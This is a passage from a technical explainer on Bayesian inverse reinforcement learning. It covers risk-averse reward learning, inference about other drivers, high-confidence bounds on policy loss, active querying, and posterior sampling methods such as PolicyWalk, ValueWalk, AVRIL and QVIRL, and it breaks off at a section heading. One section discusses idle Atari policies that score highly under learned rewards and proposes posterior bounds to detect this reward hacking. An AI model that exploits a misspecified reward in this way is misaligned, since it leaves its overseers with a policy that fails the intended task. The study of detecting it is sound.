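Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, wanted a robot to do its cautious reasoning once, before deployment, and then plan with a single reward. Their rule gives a terrain the lowest weight considered if the entropy of its posterior, a measure of how spread out the posterior is, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the terrain gets the posterior mean.

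A person drove a simulated ground robot through a village, in an area without mud, and stayed almost entirely on asphalt. The robot was then tested in three scenarios with mud. With a reward learned by maximum entropy, a common method that finds a single best fit, it spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its route in the mud. This method leaves the weight of an unseen terrain at its starting value of zero, so mud scored better than grass. With the Bayesian method, the shares were 21%, 0% and 0% under a uniform prior, and 6%, 0% and 0% under an informed prior. Avoiding the mud in the second scenario made the uniform-prior robot's path 63% longer than the maximum-entropy robot's. In the other two scenarios, their paths were about the same length.

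Judging by the entropies that Ellis and colleagues report, the cautious part of the rule appears to have played no role in this. The threshold was 0.99, and the entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so mud got its posterior mean, −0.687 or −1.253, rather than the minimum of −2. The experiment therefore compares a posterior mean with a single best fit. The mean did better, partly because the allowed weights, −2, −1, 0 and 1, have a negative average. With a threshold of 0.95, the uniform prior would have given both grass and mud −2, and the robot could no longer have told a terrain that the driver avoided from one that the driver never saw.

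### What is the other driver trying to do?

The hypotheses can also be about someone else's goal. In an inverse game, a robot observes how the other participants move and infers what they want, assuming that each pursues their own goal and reacts to the others. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, simulate a car at an intersection with an oncoming driver who will either go straight or turn left across its path. The posterior is over where the other driver is heading rather than over what is acceptable, but the decision problem is similar.

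A neural network trained on 560 recorded interactions, without labels for the drivers' goals, produces samples from the posterior. Drawing 1,000 samples takes about 7 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat while driving. One version of the planner groups the samples into two clusters and minimises the expected cost over both. Another uses only the most probable goal, a third computes a maximum-likelihood goal and ignores the prior, and a fourth draws a goal from the prior and ignores how the driver moves.

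The table gives collision rates from a study with 1,500 simulated trials. Jain and colleagues count a collision when the cars come closer together than they ever did with a planner that was given the other driver's goal.

| Planner | Other driver turns left first | Other driver turns left, robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior, expected cost | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
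| Maximum likelihood | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Prior only | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Before the other car reaches the intersection, both goals explain its motion equally well, so the maximum-likelihood goal is nearly arbitrary. In the trial that Jain and colleagues illustrate, that goal was "straight", and the robot drove on and could not brake in time. Most of the improvement came from Bayesian inference, which the single-goal planner also uses to pick the most probable goal. Planning on the full posterior brought a smaller further gain. When the robot arrived first, the full-posterior planner was also more efficient, because the single-goal planner sometimes entered the intersection at the same time as the other car and both had to brake. When the other driver went straight, the single-goal planner was the most efficient, and the full-posterior planner was occasionally too cautious.

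The posterior is useful even to the planner that did best here, which minimises an expected cost and has no aversion to risk. The mean-reward result lets such a planner average the costs, but not the goals. If the other driver may go straight or turn left, the average goal lies between the two paths, where nobody is driving, whereas the averaged cost penalises being in the way of either path. The result also assumes that nothing more will be learned, while this planner prepares for both possibilities and adapts when the other driver's intention becomes clear. The main limitation is that the simulated drivers in training and testing chose their goals from the same distribution, so the learned prior was right. Real drivers might not match it.

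### The price of caution

A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, like the pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. In the lava example, if p is 0.1 or more, the worst 10% of outcomes on the short route are all cases in which lava is forbidden, so the route's value when lava is allowed doesn't affect CVaR. The robot will take the long way for 1 point even if the short way has a 90% chance of being worth a million. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a related result from gridworlds, where the policy that was best for the true reward scored poorly on the posterior's CVaR.

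More information reduces this drawback. In a simulation where the other car's colour revealed its driver's goal, Jain and colleagues also gave their network a camera image of that car. The collision rate fell from 1.57% to 0.0% when the other driver turned left first, and the robot made substantially fewer unnecessary steering movements when the other driver went straight.

The robot can also ask the designer whether lava is allowed. Suppose asking reduces its reward by c points and the answer is always right. The robot then takes the short route if lava is allowed and the long one if not, for an average reward of 7(1 − p) + p − c = 7 − 6p − c. At p = 0.444, a robot that maximises expected reward would otherwise take the long route for 1 point, so it should ask if c is less than 3.3.

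A robot that uses only CVaR would not ask. At p = 0.444, the worst 10% of cases are all ones in which the answer is no and the robot takes the long route anyway, having lost c points by asking. It scores 1 − c for asking and 1 for not asking, so it won't ask however small c is. The worst-case rule has the same flaw. A robot that keeps only the best-fit hypothesis doesn't ask either, because it ignores the uncertainty that the question would resolve. With the mixed objective, the robot asks if c is below 6λ(1 − p), which is 1.7 points at λ = 0.5, because this objective gives weight to the average score.

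## How sure can one be that a given policy is good enough?

The agents in the previous section used the posterior to choose a policy. Often an engineer or a training run has already produced a policy, and someone has to decide whether to release it. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before letting it near a patient, the staff would want an upper bound on how much worse its way of lifting could be than the best way. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

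### A bound from 59 samples

The loss of a policy is its shortfall from the best policy for the same reward. Nobody knows the true reward, so the loss has a probability distribution, with one value for each hypothesis. Brown and Niekum bound a high quantile of this distribution, its value at risk. (The previous section took VaR from the low end of the outcomes, but for losses the bad end is the high one.) Their procedure has four steps:

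1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the value of the best policy and of the policy under test, and subtract.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the k-th loss as the upper bound, with k high enough to allow for an unlucky draw.

In the simplest case, k is N and the bound is the largest loss. Suppose we want to bound the 95th percentile. Each sampled loss has at most a 95% chance of falling below that percentile, and the bound fails only if all of them do. With 59 independent samples, the chance of this is at most 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, so the largest loss bounds the percentile with just over 95% confidence. With 58 samples the chance is 0.051, which is slightly too high. Bounding the 99th percentile takes 299 samples. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many states or features the problem has.

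In the previous section's lava example, a robot that takes the short route loses nothing if lava is allowed and 51 points if it is forbidden. If the posterior probability that lava is forbidden is 6%, the 95th percentile of the loss is 51, but there is a 2.6% chance that none of the 59 samples forbids lava, and then the procedure wrongly returns a bound of 0. If the probability is 4%, the 95th percentile is 0, but there is a 91% chance that at least one sample forbids lava, and then the procedure returns 51.

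So the largest of a few samples is often too pessimistic. With more samples we can use a lower-ranked loss. Brown and Niekum choose it with a normal approximation:

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

Here α is the quantile we want to bound, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 59 samples the formula gives the largest loss, and with 1,000 it gives the 961st smallest. The approximation is poor for small samples. With 30 samples it also gives the largest loss, but the true confidence is only 79%.

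The 95% confidence accounts only for the chance that the samples represent the posterior poorly, and it assumes that the samples are independent. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually draws rewards with a random walk, where each sample resembles the one before, so 59 consecutive samples give less information than 59 independent ones. The bound also leaves out the worst 5% of the posterior, where the loss may be any size.

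Most importantly, the calculation assumes the posterior is correct. If it is wrong, drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Brown and Niekum encountered this problem when they simulated a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. The bounds were highly accurate when β, the assumed reliability of the demonstrator, was above 1 and up to 10. With β = 50, the system treated the random actions as deliberate choices, and the bounds often fell below the true loss. They leave how to choose β for a particular person to future work.

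### Does the posterior improve on a worst-case limit?

One can bound the loss without a posterior by comparing how often the policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature, and assuming that the true reward puts all its weight on the feature where they differ most. If the demonstrator is optimal and we know their average feature counts exactly, the loss can't be higher than this difference. Brown and Niekum compared this bound with their own in a driving simulator, using a single 100-step demonstration in which the driver avoided collisions and changed lanes at random.

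| Policy under test | Collisions | Worst-case limit on loss | Bound from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case limit ranks the safe policy last because that policy spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. Collisions are less frequent than lane positions, so a difference in collisions affects the limit less. The posterior accounts for what the demonstrator did when another car was in the way, and it ranks the three policies correctly.

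In 200 random grid worlds, the bound on the 95th percentile averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as high as the true loss 98% of the time. Syed and Schapire's older theoretical bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, though it doesn't depend on a prior. Brown and Niekum generated the true rewards at random in the form that their prior assumed, so the 98% result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

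### Comparing runs instead of planning

Computing the loss for a sampled reward requires finding the best policy for it, and so does computing the likelihood. In a video game this means training an agent from scratch, which took more than 10 hours per sample on a fast graphics processor. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid the problem with a method called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX). The evidence is a set of recorded runs along with judgements about which of two runs is better. The likelihood of these judgements is

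$$P(D,\mathcal{P} \mid R) = \prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

where R(τ) is the total reward of a run and each pair (i, j) in 𝒫 means that someone preferred run j to run i. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but with a choice between two finished runs instead of a choice among actions. If a hypothesis gives the preferred run 2 points more than the other and β is 1, the judgement has a likelihood of 0.88. The computer only has to add up rewards along runs that already exist.

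The method works as follows:

1. **Learn the features.** A neural network compresses each short stack of game frames into 64 numbers. It learns by predicting which action the player took between two frames, what comes next and how far apart two frames are, by reconstructing the picture, and by predicting which of two runs ranks higher. It never sees the game score.
2. **Freeze the network.** The reward of a state is now a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, and only the 64 weights remain uncertain.
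3. **Add up the features of each run once.** The total reward of a run under any set of weights is then a single multiplication of two lists of 64 numbers.
4. **Sample the weights** with a random walk. With 66 preferences, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor.

Testing a policy also takes little compute. Brown and colleagues run it 100 times, average the summed features and multiply the result by each sampled weight vector. The 5th percentile of the resulting returns is the lower bound on the policy's return. Bounding the loss would still require finding the best policy for each sampled reward. Because the return is in arbitrary units, the bound is useful for comparing policies but doesn't show whether a single policy is good enough.

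Giving up planning reduces accuracy when there are few demonstrations. On small grid worlds with two demonstrations each, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had an average loss of 0.044, compared with 1.779 for Bayesian REX. With 20 demonstrations, Bayesian REX did slightly better (0.006 against 0.009), although it learned from ranked random runs and the standard method learned from optimal ones. When both methods received only optimal demonstrations, the standard method was better.

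### Results on Atari games

For each of five Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recorded runs by partly trained agents and ranked all 66 pairs by true game score. They then trained new agents on the posterior mean reward and on the best-fit reward. The table compares the new agents' average scores over 30 runs with those of T-REX, an earlier method that learns one maximum-likelihood reward from the same rankings.

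| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | Best-fit reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

All the agents in the table scored higher than the best demonstration, which is possible because even a ranking of mediocre runs gives information about what makes one run better than another. Agents trained on the mean reward outscored T-REX in three of the five games, so keeping a posterior did not reduce performance much. However, the rankings came from the game score and contained no mistakes, whereas rankings by people would contain some.

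### Policies that do nothing

In these games, better runs also tend to last longer, so the learned reward may give a few points just for surviving. To test this, Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that never presses a button. In Beam Rider, where the player shoots down alien ships, this policy scores zero but survives until the emulator stops the game after almost 100,000 steps. They compared it with four agents, A to D, from different stages of training. The table shows the weakest and strongest of the four.

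| Beam Rider policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest agent) | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| D (strongest agent) | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle policy has the highest mean return. It earns only about 0.001 points per step, compared with 0.019 for D, but it earns them for much longer. Some of the sampled rewards give idling a small penalty instead, which adds up over 100,000 steps. The 5th percentile of its return is therefore far below zero, so anyone who checked it would know that something was wrong with the policy. Brown and colleagues suggest using such bounds to detect reward hacking.

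The results for the other games are mixed. The bound was also lower for the idle policy than for any other policy in Enduro, a racing game, and it was low in Space Invaders, where an idle player soon dies. In Seaquest, however, the posterior wrongly gave the idle policy both a high mean and a high 5th percentile, so the test missed it. Adding one more ranked run, of idle play, fixed the problem, but someone has to suspect the problem before they can add the run.

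In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the bound gave a false alarm. The agent trained on the best-fit reward scored 401 points, about ten times as many as D, but its 5th percentile was −370. The idle policy, which never releases the ball, had a bound of 1.0, higher than the weakest agent's 0.5. Someone choosing by this bound would have preferred the idle policy to the best player. Brown and colleagues explain that no demonstration had scored more than 32, so the rankings left open the possibility that a player should hit only the lower bricks. After they added one run of each policy to the ranking, the bound for the good player rose to 289 and the bound for the idle policy fell to −13.5.

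An earlier version of the method, in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), produced a different result for the same game. The idle policy had the lowest bound, −134.9, and the best-fit agent had the highest, 75.7. That version learned its features from the rankings alone and let the idle policy run for about 100,000 steps instead of 7,000. Such choices can evidently determine whether the bound identifies a bad policy, and one cannot detect their effect from the bound alone.

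A test with human play gives some better evidence. Brown and colleagues recorded four runs of Beam Rider, each exactly 1,000 steps long, so their length could not reveal the ranking. The player deliberately played well in the first, played poorly in the second, only pretended to shoot at the enemies in the third and flew into their bullets in the fourth. The 5th percentiles were 5.8, 4.5, 2.4 and 0.8, the same order as the true scores. Brown and colleagues state that the bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk has explored the posterior and the preferences are accurate.

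### Asking where the loss could be largest

In Breakout, two well-chosen runs were enough to correct the bounds. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) uses the posterior to choose which states to ask a person about. Its method, ActiveVaR, takes the policy that is best for the current best-fit reward and bounds its loss separately for each possible starting state. It asks the person what to do in the state with the highest bound, updates the posterior with the answer, and repeats until the highest bound falls below a threshold, which can be a percentage of the best possible return. Earlier methods had no such stopping rule because they measured uncertainty about actions or rewards, not how much the robot might lose.

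In one example, a person places a vase in the middle of a table. They may want the vase in the middle, anywhere on the table, or close to a particular cup. The robot imagines 50 rearranged tables and asks about the one where its best guess of where to put the vase could be furthest from the right place. In 100 simulated trials, choosing questions this way led to smaller errors than asking about random arrangements, and the bound on the 95th percentile of the error stayed above the worst actual error.

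ActiveVaR can also show the person a run that starts in the riskiest state and ask which parts were good or bad. A method that picks the run with the highest expected information learned more from each question, but it took 866 seconds to choose a question, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. ActiveVaR had only a small advantage over random questions in grid worlds where almost any state was informative. In a grid world with few informative states, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

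*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness of ActiveVaR. The loss from a starting state includes mistakes that the robot makes later, so the riskiest state to start from isn't always the best place to ask. Suppose a robot first chooses between +2 and −2 points, then between +10 and −10, and doesn't know which action is which in each choice. The possible loss is larger from the first state, because it includes the second choice, so ActiveVaR asks there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and either state equally likely as the start, asking at the first choice leaves an expected loss of 9.5, while asking at the second would leave 1.

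### A rule with a guarantee

Bajgar and colleagues therefore look at the loss from a single decision. For a state s and an alternative action a, they define

$$\Delta(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

This is how much better a would have been than the action the policy takes, if the agent acted optimally afterwards. They label the policy's action "correct" relative to a if Δ is zero, "approximately correct" if Δ is below ε(1 − γ), and "not correct" otherwise. Here ε is the total loss we are willing to accept and γ is the discount factor. The labels E for all states and actions are uncertain, because they depend on the true reward. The method, PAC-EIG, asks for a demonstration τ from the starting state s₀ that promises the most information about them:

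$$\alpha(s_0) = I(\tau; E \mid s_0, \mathcal{D})$$

I is the mutual information, or how much seeing τ is expected to reduce uncertainty about E, given the demonstrations 𝒟 so far. The program estimates it by drawing Q-values from the posterior, simulating a demonstration for each draw, and checking how much more probable that demonstration is under its own labels than on average.

The comparison has to cover each alternative action separately. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two others, worth +50 and −100, but doesn't know which of those two is which. If it takes the safe action, its loss is certain to be 50. Under a rule based only on the size of the loss, the agent would have nothing to learn, although a single demonstration would probably show which action is worth 50.

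The guarantee concerns a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), which means that its loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. If a policy loses ε or more in total, it must lose at least ε(1 − γ) through its choice in some state.
2. If no policy is PAC yet, the current one has at least a δ/|S| chance of making such a mistake in some state, where |S| is the number of states.
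3. While it is learning, the system always picks the action most likely to be optimal, so its choice in that state also has a reasonable chance of being right. A demonstrator would act differently in the two cases, so watching one there provides at least a certain minimum of information.
4. The uncertainty about the labels is finite to begin with, so it must run out after a finite number of demonstrations.

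For |A| actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

$$\frac{4\ln(3)\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

This is far too many demonstrations to be practical. In one of the experiments, a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 9 trillion. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. It is useful because it rules out getting stuck, which can happen with a method that requests demonstrations wherever the demonstrator's action is hardest to predict. In a small grid with a "jail" that nobody can leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so that method queried the jail every time and learned nothing. PAC-EIG and a variant that seeks information about the reward itself both found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 trials.

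The guarantee assumes a finite number of states, known transition probabilities and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose β is known. The probability 1 − δ is a probability under the posterior, as in Brown and Niekum's bound, so its accuracy depends on the prior and the model of the demonstrator. Both were correct in the experiments, because the simulated demonstrators followed the model and the rewards came from the prior.

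The version that weights each decision by how often the policy visits the state gave the best results. On the 10 × 10 grid, where runs could start in only two places, it reached zero true loss and met the PAC condition by the 50th question, well ahead of ActiveVaR. On an 8 × 8 grid where runs could start anywhere, ActiveVaR did about as well as the new methods. The theorems cover the unweighted version, which performed about as well as ActiveVaR on the 10 × 10 grid.

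## How is the posterior approximated when it cannot be computed exactly?

The bounds in the previous section use rewards drawn from the posterior, and drawing them is often the hardest part. The park example needed no draws because its four hypotheses fit in a table, but an 8 × 8 grid with ten possible reward values per square has 10⁶⁴ possible reward functions.

The candidates are too numerous to list, and each one takes a lot of computation to evaluate. The likelihood of a demonstration depends on the Q-values, which a program has to compute by solving a planning problem for each candidate. In a small grid this takes a fraction of a second. For more complicated tasks, Chan and van der Schaar point out that training a neural network to estimate Q-values easily takes hours, and the inference would have to repeat it thousands of times. At two hours each, 5,000 candidates would take more than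 a year.

### PolicyWalk: a random walk over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir drew their samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It belongs to a family called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves at random from one candidate to the next in such a way that, in the long run, it spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. PolicyWalk restricts the rewards to a grid with spacing δ and works as follows:

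1. Pick a random reward function and find the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Compute the value of every action under the proposed reward, assuming that the old policy continues afterwards. If some action now beats the one the policy chooses, update the policy with a few steps of planning.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed reward by that of the current one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move there. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
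5. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

Step 4 needs only a ratio, so the sum over all hypotheses in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels out.

The walker who went round the lawn shows why this works. The likelihoods of the detour were 0.119, 0.500 and 0.881 for an extra penalty of 0, 1 or 2 points per grass square, and the priors were equal. Suppose the program proposes a step up or down with equal probability, and stays put if the step would leave the list. From a penalty of 1, it always accepts a move to 2, but it accepts a move to 0 only 24% of the time (0.119/0.500). From a penalty of 2, it accepts 57% of proposed moves back to 1. In the long run, it spends 7.9%, 33.3% and 58.7% of its time at penalties of 0, 1 and 2, which are the posteriors from the table. To answer a safety query, we count the recorded rewards that forbid the state.

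Step 3 avoids most of the planning. A small change in the reward usually leaves the best policy the same or nearly the same. As long as the policy stays the same, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so the program can compute them directly.

The walk still has to run long enough. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior over N states, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the posterior grows only as N² log(1/ε). The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They say this is hardly a restriction because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but the Boltzmann formula depends on the product of the rewards and β, the demonstrator's reliability. Shrinking the rewards alone therefore amounts to assuming a much less reliable demonstrator, and if we raise β to compensate, the bound in the proof grows exponentially with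 N. This makes the theorem little help in deciding when to stop a real run.

Other methods plan less often. Michini and How, in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, concentrate the computation on states near the demonstrations, although safety queries often concern states elsewhere. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates the likelihood from a set of training tasks with known rewards. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, from the previous section, needs no planning, but someone has to rank the recorded runs.

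### ValueWalk: from Q-values back to rewards

Computing Q-values from a reward means planning ahead over many steps. Computing the reward from Q-values takes one step. If Q(s,a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s, we subtract the discounted value of whatever state comes next, and the remainder is the reward for that one action:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

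Suppose a proposal gives the step onto the lawn a Q-value of −4 and the best continuation from the first grass square a value of −2. Without discounting, the reward for the step is −4 − (−2) = −2, a loss of 1 point for taking any step and 1 more for the grass.

Bajgar and colleagues built their sampler, ValueWalk, on this asymmetry. It walks through Q-values instead of rewards, and each round has five steps:

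1. Propose a Q-value for every action in every state.
2. Find the best action in each state, or a smooth approximation to it.
3. Compute the rewards with the equation above.
4. Look up the prior probability of those rewards, and multiply it by a factor that corrects for walking through Q-values when the prior is over rewards.
5. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations directly from the Q-values, multiply it by the result of step 4, and accept or reject the proposal.

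Because every step is a simple formula, the program can also calculate the direction in which the posterior probability rises. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC, uses this information to propose distant candidates that are still plausible. PolicyWalk instead moves to an immediate neighbour, so it produces long runs of nearly identical rewards.

Bajgar and colleagues timed both methods on small grids, along with a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian proposals. The table lists how many seconds each took per effective sample, a measure that corrects for correlation between successive draws.

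| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take about four hours to draw the 59 independent samples that Brown and Niekum's bound requires, and ValueWalk would take 45 seconds. Better proposals account for a factor of 13 in this speedup, and the switch to Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24. On the 9-state grid, the two methods' samples did not differ significantly in any state, as expected if both sample the true posterior.

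That grid also shows what a good approximation has to reproduce. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, which is worth 10 points. The square between them is a hazard worth −30, so the demonstrator goes around it. In nearly all the samples, the hazard has a lower reward than the two squares below it. The goal's reward is usually positive, but it can be negative if the other squares are worse still, because the demonstrator might be hurrying to the exit to escape them. The rewards of different squares therefore depend on each other, and the distribution of the hazard's reward has a long tail of very low values.

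When there are too many states to list a Q-value for each one, ValueWalk represents the Q-values with a neural network and samples the network's parameters. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, this took 2 to 19 hours on a graphics card, even though the largest network had only two layers of 24 units.

### AVRIL: one Q-function for the whole distribution

Variational inference approximates the posterior by optimization instead of a random walk. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and the program adjusts their parameters to find the one closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar used this approach in Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), where one neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state.

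The likelihood still needs Q-values, and each reward in the distribution has its own. Chan and van der Schaar keep only one set, produced by a second network, and tie the two networks together. Training maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')} \Big[\log P_\beta(a \mid s, Q) \;-\; \text{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

where q is the fitted distribution over rewards and p the prior. The first term is higher when the Q-values make the demonstrator's actions probable under the Boltzmann formula. The second term penalises q for moving away from the prior (KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two distributions are). The third term takes the reward implied by the Q-values and requires it to be probable under q, and λ sets how strictly.

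AVRIL needs a single training run instead of solving thousands of planning problems, and on the control tasks that run took one to five minutes. It also needs no simulator, so it can learn from hospital records without anyone trying out policies on patients. From intensive-care data, it learned a reward for ventilating a patient, which rises as the patient's blood oxygen level falls below average, but there is no true reward to compare this with. Chan and van der Schaar call learning one policy for the whole distribution "theoretically suspect" and say that there is room for more exact methods.

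The approximation q describes the uncertainty around only one set of Q-values, but the true posterior also contains other sets that would explain the demonstrations. The width of q also depends heavily on λ. If the mean of q lies at the implied reward, the objective is highest when the variance of q is (1 − λ) times the prior variance, whatever the demonstrations contain, so the variance shrinks to zero at λ = 1. In a grid with five actions and one reward per square, the third term may count five times for each reward, in which case the variance would reach zero at λ = 0.2.

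In a test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on a grid of nine squares, the width of the approximate posterior depended strongly on the parameter λ. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the squares, where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight squares, and with λ = 0.1, the distribution was almost the same as the prior. Without the true posterior for comparison, one cannot tell which λ gives the right width.

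### A joint distribution over Q-values

The method that gives *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* its title (QVIRL for short) keeps the speed of curve fitting but treats the Q-values as uncertain too. It comes from the group that built ValueWalk. Training repeats these steps:

1. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers, the embedding.
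2. A formula compares the embeddings of two state-action pairs to determine how strongly their Q-values are correlated. This gives a joint Gaussian distribution over all the Q-values.
3. The program subtracts the discounted value of the next state, as in ValueWalk, to get the mean and variance of each reward.
4. It computes the probability of the demonstrator's actions, taking the uncertainty about the Q-values into account.
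5. It adjusts the network so that the demonstrations become more probable and the rewards stay close to the prior.

The correlations in step 2 determine how much the method claims to know about a reward. If there is one possible next state, the variance of the reward is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\text{Cov}(Q, V') + \gamma^2\sigma_{V'}^2$$

where V′ is the value of the next state. Suppose Q and V′ each have a standard deviation of 10, and γ is 0.9. If they are uncorrelated, the reward has a standard deviation of 13.5. If their correlation is 0.99, because both depend on the same distant goal, it is only 1.7. The total value of a path can thus be very uncertain while the value of one step on it is well known.

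Steps 3 and 4 require approximations. In step 3, the value of the next state is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, and the maximum of Gaussians is not Gaussian. QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that has approximately the same mean and variance, using Clark's 1961 technique. Step 4 uses a formula that moves the predicted probabilities closer together when the gap between two actions is uncertain. With β = 2 and a known gap of 1 point, the predicted probability of the better action is 0.88. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, this falls to 0.70.

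### A test on 100 random grids

The QVIRL team compared the three newer methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. They drew the reward of each square from a Gaussian with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3, and simulated five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. For each grid, they used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference posterior. They chose AVRIL's λ to match the reference as closely as possible on ten other grids, which gave AVRIL some advantage.

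| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whose true reward is inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from the reference rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from the reference's predicted actions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

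AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 52.1% of states. If the misses fell evenly on both sides, the true reward was below the interval in about 24% of states, rather than the expected 5%. ValueWalk and QVIRL were well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies.

Good calibration is easier to achieve here than it may appear, because the methods' prior was the distribution that generated the rewards, and they were given the demonstrator's true β. A system that ignored the demonstrations and always answered with the prior would also have intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time, and its log density would be about −2.52, barely worse than QVIRL's. So these two measures can identify an overconfident method like AVRIL, but a good score doesn't show that a method has learned much. QVIRL's predicted actions were also only a little closer to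 the reference than AVRIL's.

The policies better indicate what each method learned. In the next table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the best policy under the true reward. The "mean" policies maximise the average return over each method's posterior, and the "CVaR" policies maximise the average over its worst 10%. The last two columns evaluate every policy on the ValueWalk samples, which favours ValueWalk's own policies.

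| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average over the reference posterior | Worst 10% of the reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best under the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
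| Random | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

QVIRL's mean policy is close to ValueWalk's, and AVRIL's is worse than acting at random. The cautious version of QVIRL lowered average return by 17 points and raised return in the worst 10% by only 0.7 points, much less than the standard error of about 3. The team notes that QVIRL's worst-case return is lower than ValueWalk's and takes this as a sign that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior, which matter most for safety queries, less faithfully than the mean.

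### Why the best policy scores −4

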